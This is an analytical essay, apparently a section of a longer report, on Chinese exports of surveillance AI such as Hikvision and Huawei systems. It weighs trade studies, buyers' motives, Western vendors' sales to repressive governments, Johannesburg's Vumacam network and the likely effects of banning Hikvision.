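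US firms could also distort the American figures by not publicising sales to autocrats. Excluding the United States from comparisons between China and the rest of the world changes the results little. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced restrictions on such sales, the first in 2018. When only deals up to 2017 are counted, the Chinese estimate falls to 0.166 with a standard error of 0.099 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. The American estimate becomes −0.230, which indicates a tilt towards mature democracies. These restrictions therefore don't explain the difference between the two countries.

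These estimates cover Chinese suppliers as a group, not Hikvision in particular, and, like the AIGS Index, probably miss many of Hikvision's sales through distributors. Among the roughly 5% of deals with a known value, the median Chinese contract was $22.5 million, which suggests that the data lean towards large projects. The missing sales could make Hikvision's customers look either more or less autocratic than they are.

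### Purchases in years of unrest

If governments buy Chinese AI to control their populations, purchases should rise when people protest. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world, and compared each autocracy or weak democracy with itself over time. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the probability of a Chinese AI deal in the same year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the controls. The standard errors are between 4 and 5 points, so the estimates are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

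Imports of Chinese AI did not rise in the years before the unrest, which makes it less likely that the governments were already increasing their purchases. After unrest, imports of other frontier technologies showed no clear increase, and neither did mature democracies' imports of Chinese AI. Purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern to AI imports, but Chinese investment and construction did not. These results suggest that governments under pressure were looking for means of control, and that China wasn't simply giving them more attention.

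GDELT's count of unrest is broad, though, and includes demands, investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence. The same-year timing is also surprisingly quick for city-wide systems, although a government may speed up a project it has already planned.

The economists conclude that unrest leads countries to import Chinese AI but not American AI, though their estimates for US exports are too imprecise to establish the difference. Those estimates are also positive, from 0.110 to 0.236, with standard errors of around 0.14 or 0.15, so they are compatible with no effect and with quite a large one.

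### Whether the technology entrenches its buyers

To study entrenchment, the economists used an index of how elections work, covering fairness, media bias, violence and the presence of monitors. They compared its level in 2005–2007 with that at the end of the period. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese AI during high unrest had larger declines. An increase of one standard deviation in such imports was associated with a fall of 0.556 on the index (standard error 0.209). Mature democracies showed no consistent decline.

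The economists suggest that the purchases and the worsening elections may both result from a government's decision to tighten control, and they do not attribute the decline to the imports. A ruler who is already harassing the opposition may also order cameras, and elections might have deteriorated just as much without them.

In their American comparison, imports of US surveillance AI during unrest were associated with a similar fall of 0.671, although the standard error of 0.360 makes this estimate less certain. If something specific to Chinese technology were damaging elections, the fall would probably be smaller with American equipment. The data are too noisy to rule out such a difference, but they do not support the idea that Chinese systems are worse for democracy than American ones.

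Two other results weaken the case. When the economists counted only smart city deals, the ones closest to the African projects, the fall shrank to 0.206 (standard error 0.240), indistinguishable from zero. In the main analysis, peaceful elections and election monitoring declined most clearly, while the measure of fair elections did not clearly fall. The peaceful-elections measure includes riots and protests after a vote, so it partly overlaps with the unrest that defines the import variable. But the overall result holds after controlling for total unrest, and a separate analysis that follows countries from year to year does find a decline in fair elections.

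The most direct test is whether heavy importers were less likely to become democracies. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported an above-median amount of Chinese AI during high unrest, one became a consolidated democracy (4.7%), compared with five of the 23 that imported less (21.7%). This difference comes from only six transitions. By our calculation, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.19. If imports made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this unusual almost one time in five. The economists warn that the sample is small, and they attribute any entrenchment to a broad set of tactics that includes weapons and weaker electoral institutions as well as AI.

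The economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues warned in the abstract of their 2023 working paper that exporting the surveillance state could "enhance and beget more autocracies abroad". They dropped that warning from the 2025 abstract, although a softer version remains in the text. Kao lists the study as a working paper that the *American Economic Review* has invited them to resubmit.

Better evidence that surveillance AI can suppress unrest comes from inside China. In "AI-tocracy", published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023, the same four economists found that local unrest led Chinese authorities to buy more face recognition, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The firms that won the contracts also became more likely to export. This supports the idea that repression at home helped create an export industry. The same products may not work as well for foreign governments,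 because few have China's police numbers, identity records and control over courts and the press.

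## The argument that buyers and Western vendors matter as much

Researchers who doubt that China is exporting a model of surveillance argue that mayors, police chiefs and presidents have their own reasons, often crime, for wanting these systems, and would want them whatever China's foreign policy was. They also point out that firms in democracies sell similar tools, sometimes to the same customers. If both arguments hold, Hikvision is meeting a demand it did not create, and keeping it out of a country would do little more than change which company supplies the cameras.

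The demand-side explanation also covers buyers with bad motives, such as a government that wants cameras to watch its opponents. The trade study's finding that purchases rise with unrest therefore fits both this explanation and the opposing one.

### What buyers want from the systems

In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, a paper for the Washington think tank Brookings, Greitens (2020) identified Chinese safe city systems and similar policing platforms in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. She did not count cities that had only bought Hikvision cameras. Huawei was the largest supplier, so the results describe Chinese firms as a group, and Huawei more than Hikvision.

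Greitens found that countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt Chinese surveillance platforms, and that a country's level of democracy made little difference. The crime correlation is evidence of buyers' motives that doesn't depend on what officials say, although other traits shared by high-crime countries may explain it. Greitens also found more adoption in countries that were strategically important to China, which supports the view that emphasizes China's role.

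Mayors, provincial governors and heads of public safety often choose these systems. Voters and superiors judge these officials on crime, tourism, investment and jobs, sometimes with an election approaching. Greitens argues that China's closed, ready-made systems may appeal to them because they are quicker to get running than the open systems the United States prefers. An official can choose one for that reason without any interest in how China is governed.

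The most detailed study of demand in Africa is DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), which Bulelani Jili wrote after 11 months of fieldwork in Nairobi. Kenya's government wanted protection from terrorism, especially after an attack on a Nairobi shopping centre killed 67 people in 2013. In Uganda and South Africa, the main stated reason was crime. All three governments also wanted to close gaps in their digital infrastructure, and Chinese equipment was affordable, partly because of soft loans.

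Kenya kept buying surveillance cameras after an earlier system failed. In 2012 it hired a Chinese firm, Nanjing Les Information Technology, to supply cameras for about $3.8 million. Most of those in central Nairobi stopped working within months, the control-room manual was in Chinese, and the police had not learned to run the system. The government then turned to Huawei for 1,800 high-definition cameras and a new command centre. DFRLab reports that crime later rose in areas with these systems. The second purchase suggests that Kenya's demand was real, though cheap credit also makes it easier to buy again after a failure.

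Officials' accounts of their motives may be unreliable, since few would tell a visiting researcher that they wanted cameras to track the opposition. Opposition leaders in Uganda say the government uses its Huawei system for this purpose.

In Thailand, Feldstein found no sign that Chinese companies were pressing the government to buy advanced surveillance. An interior ministry official told him that China "doesn't give AI—Thais have to ask". Officials may also want such systems for prestige. A Thai technology expert recalled a minister boasting about a smart city in Phuket that turned out to offer free internet to tourists. Yet Hikvision's cameras were common in Thailand by 2021. Many probably belonged to shops and households, which buy cameras without encouragement from Chinese diplomats.

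Feldstein also separates the decision to buy AI surveillance from the decision to abuse it. He argues that whether a country uses it for repression depends most on the quality of its governance, meaning its human rights record, the rule of law and independent institutions that can hold officials to account. The claim is plausible but partly circular, because this definition of governance includes a government's past abuses, which are bound to be a good guide to its future ones.

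Institutions that look good on paper may also offer less protection than he suggests. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, including number-plate readers in the United States, face-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in Xinjiang. They found that many of the same features enabled authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, including gaps in regulation and users who did not follow the rules for human oversight. They had expected these features to differ greatly between political systems. Six hand-picked cases cannot show how common these failures are, and the consequences in Britain and Xinjiang are hardly comparable. But the cases are a reason to look at how police use a system as well as who made it.

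### Western sales to repressive governments

Feldstein's main example of a country with mixed suppliers is Saudi Arabia. Huawei was helping build safe cities there, the British arms maker BAE had sold mass surveillance systems, Japan's NEC was selling face-recognition cameras, and Google was setting up cloud servers. In his 2022 essay, Feldstein added that BAE's products included technology for intercepting internet traffic. The AIGS Index also found American suppliers in 32 countries.

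The Saudi case is good evidence that companies from democracies will sell to an autocracy, but weaker evidence that one supplier could replace another, because the four companies mostly sold different things. Cloud servers and equipment for intercepting emails cannot replace street cameras. Of the four suppliers' products, NEC's cameras are the closest substitute for Hikvision's. Poorer governments also have fewer choices than Saudi Arabia, which can afford to spread its purchases among several countries, as Feldstein says governments with ample resources deliberately do.

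China's police bought heavily from American firms, according to *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation based on leaked emails, procurement records and more than 100 interviews. Dell and its then subsidiary VMware sold cloud software and storage to police, and to organisations supplying police data, in Tibet and Xinjiang as late as 2022. Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI to camera systems. Hikvision was one of these partners until American sanctions in 2019, so American chipmakers helped develop the AI in its cameras.

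IBM's case shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. Landasoft, a Shanghai firm that had resold IBM's i2 police analysis software, copied that software to build a platform for police in Xinjiang. In one week of 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and police detained most of them. IBM told Kang that it had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and had no record of i2 sales to Xinjiang's police. Dell and Intel said they followed export control policies, and Nvidia said it does not work with police in China.

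Most of the AI sales in that investigation date from before 2019, but there are newer examples involving European firms. In *Made in Spain*, Schmidt, Aggarwal and Carrascón (2026) found that much of the face-recognition software India is introducing to monitor millions of people comes from a Spanish company, Herta Security. India holds competitive elections, though V-Dem has classified it as an electoral autocracy. The Pulitzer Center reports that the French company Idemia helped build biometric databases that Colombian police use to monitor public spaces.

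The EU's privacy and AI laws do not cover what European companies sell outside the bloc, as Investigate Europe's *Exporting Surveillance* points out. Separate export controls exist, but serious flaws in how governments apply them have let surveillance technology reach abusive buyers, according to Human Rights Watch's *European Union Surveillance Technology Sold to Rights Violators* (2026).

Buyers can also turn to suppliers outside China and the West. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported that Russia's NtechLab signed face-recognition contracts with state and semi-state bodies in Iran between 2020 and 2022. The AIGS Index had listed only Hikvision there.

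Herta and NtechLab are known for recognition software. Their sales show that a government can get the AI for surveillance from many places, but are weaker evidence about who else could supply tens of thousands of cheap cameras.

### Vumacam's cameras and software

Johannesburg has a large surveillance network that combines Hikvision cameras with Western and Israeli software. Vumacam, the private company that runs it, had more than 6,600 cameras by 2022, over 5,000 of them in the city. Vumacam worked with Hikvision and the Swedish company Axis on the hardware, according to the Pulitzer Center's *South Africa's Private Surveillance Machine Is Fueling a Digital Apartheid* (2022), an investigation by Karen Hao and Heidi Swart. DFRLab also lists Huawei cameras in the city, but the article it cites for this does not mention them. Vice's *Smart CCTV Networks Are Driving an AI-Powered Apartheid in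 South Africa* (2019) is the source for the Israeli program in the table.

| Layer | Supplier | Job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cameras | Hikvision (China) and Axis (Sweden) | Film the street |
| Video management | Milestone (Denmark) | Handles the video streams |
| Live analysis | iSentry, from IntelexVision (UK) | Flags unusual behaviour |
| Review after an incident | BriefCam (Israel) | Condenses long recordings |
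| Operators' platform | Proof 360, from Vumacam (South Africa) | Shows alerts and matches number plates |

The video travels over fibre-optic cable to control rooms run by security companies. iSentry, originally developed for the Australian military, learns what is normal for each camera from about 100 hours of footage, then sends anything unusual to a human operator. Hao and Swart watched it flag a man for running and a woman for standing in a hall while texting. The operator dismissed both alerts.

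Number plates allow more precise tracking. Proof 360 compares passing cars with a police database of vehicles linked to crime and with lists that its users compile. A security company can add a plate to the shared list before anyone reports a crime to the police. The system deletes the entry after 48 hours if it has no police case number, but this rule doesn't cover a company's private list. Vumacam says it does not use face recognition and won't consider using it until the technology is adequately regulated.

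The police are closely involved even though the network is private. Police departments can rent camera feeds, and officers sometimes ask security companies for access to avoid the paperwork of opening an enquiry. One officer spent a full day in a company's control room. IntelexVision lists the South African Police Service as a user of iSentry. The provincial government has signed an agreement with Vumacam that includes plans for 6,000 cameras in crime hotspots, according to the Gauteng Provincial Legislature's *Gauteng Legislature’s Safety Committee applauds partnership between GPG and Vuma Cam*.

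Vumacam's example supports the argument about both buyers and Western vendors. South Africa records more than four times as many homicides per person as the United States, and private customers were paying about $50 a month for each camera in 2019. At that price, renting the 159 cameras in two of the suburbs would cost about $8,000 a month. Hikvision's cameras are also the easiest part of the system to replace, because Vumacam already buys cameras from Axis and gets its behaviour analysis elsewhere. But South Africa is a democracy with an unusually large private security industry, so Vumacam is a poor guide to a presidential safe city project paid for with a Chinese loan.

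### Hikvision's defence and the case against it

Hikvision told the Associated Press that it conducts due diligence to prevent abuse of its products and "categorically" rejects any suggestion that it is involved or complicit in repression. The AP published the statement in *US tech enabled China’s surveillance empire*, an investigation of surveillance in Nepal, where thousands of Tibetan refugees live. People there whom police consider likely to protest face detention before sensitive dates.

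Due diligence is difficult when Hikvision sells through distributors, but in Nepal it sells to the police and government, so it knows who the customer is. Hikvision's defence would be more convincing if it gave examples of sales it had turned down.

Hikvision's cloud products for linking cameras in Nepal, including Hik-Connect, rely on Amazon Web Services. A template for Nepali government tenders requires cameras to work with Hik-Connect. Amazon said it complies with US law and does not itself offer surveillance infrastructure.

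Nepal's experience also weakens the claim that buyers simply get what they ask for. In 2013 its police considered buying an American radio system for the two largest cities. A system from the Chinese firm Hytera cost a fraction of the price, and China donated it, at a value of $5.5 million. China also wanted coverage near the Tibetan border, and Nepal agreed. A retired officer recalled that a police envoy from the Chinese embassy later visited regularly, leafed through company brochures and asked whether the police wanted anything. This differs sharply from the Thai official's account. China donated radios, not Hikvision cameras, but the case shows how a supplier's government can make a system both cheaper and larger.

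Loans can have a similar effect. In 2018 the Philippines agreed to a 12,000-camera system from Huawei and a Chinese construction firm, with China Eximbank due to lend about 94% of the roughly $400 million cost. Local demand mattered, since the interior department wanted to cut crime by 15%, but the department would probably have found it much harder to fund the system from its own budget. According to Feldstein, Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan might not have obtained such technology without Chinese soft loans. In Africa such loans also pay for Hikvision equipment, according to the law firm CMS's *AI Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa Privacy Rights and Regulatory Gaps*.

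Suppliers and their critics also disagree about who is responsible for how the technology is used after a sale. A Huawei executive in Kenya argued that his company installs and maintains the technology while the police decide how to use it. In the DFRLab study, Jili objects that responsibility is not all or nothing and that a seller can share it with the buyer. Their separate responsibilities are even less clear if the seller helps to operate the system. Feldstein cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents.

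The availability of other sellers does not settle the moral question either. If Axis or Dahua would have filled an order that Hikvision took, Hikvision's refusal might not have protected anyone, but by taking it the company would still have helped with whatever the police did. The same applies to Dell in Xinjiang. Whether a ban would reduce surveillance is a separate question.

### What happens if a country bars Hikvision

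A country that bars Hikvision should end up with about as many cameras from other makers if buyers' demand drives the trade, but with fewer if Chinese prices and credit drive it. The size of the drop would depend on how much access to those prices and credit the country loses along with Hikvision.

Suppose a city has $10 million and each installed camera costs $1,000, of which $200 goes to Hikvision and the rest to poles, cables, storage and labour. These prices are invented. If a rival's camera costs $400, the total rises to $1,200 and the city can afford about 8,300 cameras instead of 10,000, or one-sixth fewer, even though the camera itself costs twice as much. But if a Chinese bank was lending 94% of the money and withdraws, the remaining $600,000 buys only 500 cameras at the higher price. The city might then borrow elsewhere, as Zambia did from Citibank for part of its safe city project,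 though probably on worse terms.

A ban on Hikvision alone would therefore probably do little to reduce surveillance. Dahua and Uniview, another Chinese camera maker, sell similar products, and a Chinese bank could finance those instead. Barring all Chinese suppliers would also rule out the tied loans, so it would affect poor governments much more than rich ones.

The nearest evidence on substitution comes from China, where the restrictions limited American sales rather than Chinese ones. Sales of American surveillance technology there slowed considerably from 2019, after sanctions and public anger over Xinjiang. Kang found that Chinese firms built on the American technology and in some cases replaced it, though Nvidia and Intel chips remain critical to Chinese policing systems. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study of government and corporate records by the research organisation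 C4ADS, describes procurement networks in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong designed to keep ahead of sanctions and export controls.

Surveillance in China continued after the country lost many American suppliers. But China has a huge domestic industry and a government willing to pay for replacements, and Zambia or Nepal could not respond in the same way.

A better test would compare the number of cameras, the software and the police searches in a city before and after it removed its Hikvision cameras. The United States and Canada, which have some of the strictest measures, are rich democracies that can afford other brands. Their measures also restrict particular companies' equipment, not face recognition itself. Even if every American city replaced its Hikvision cameras one for one, a government dependent on a Chinese loan might act differently.
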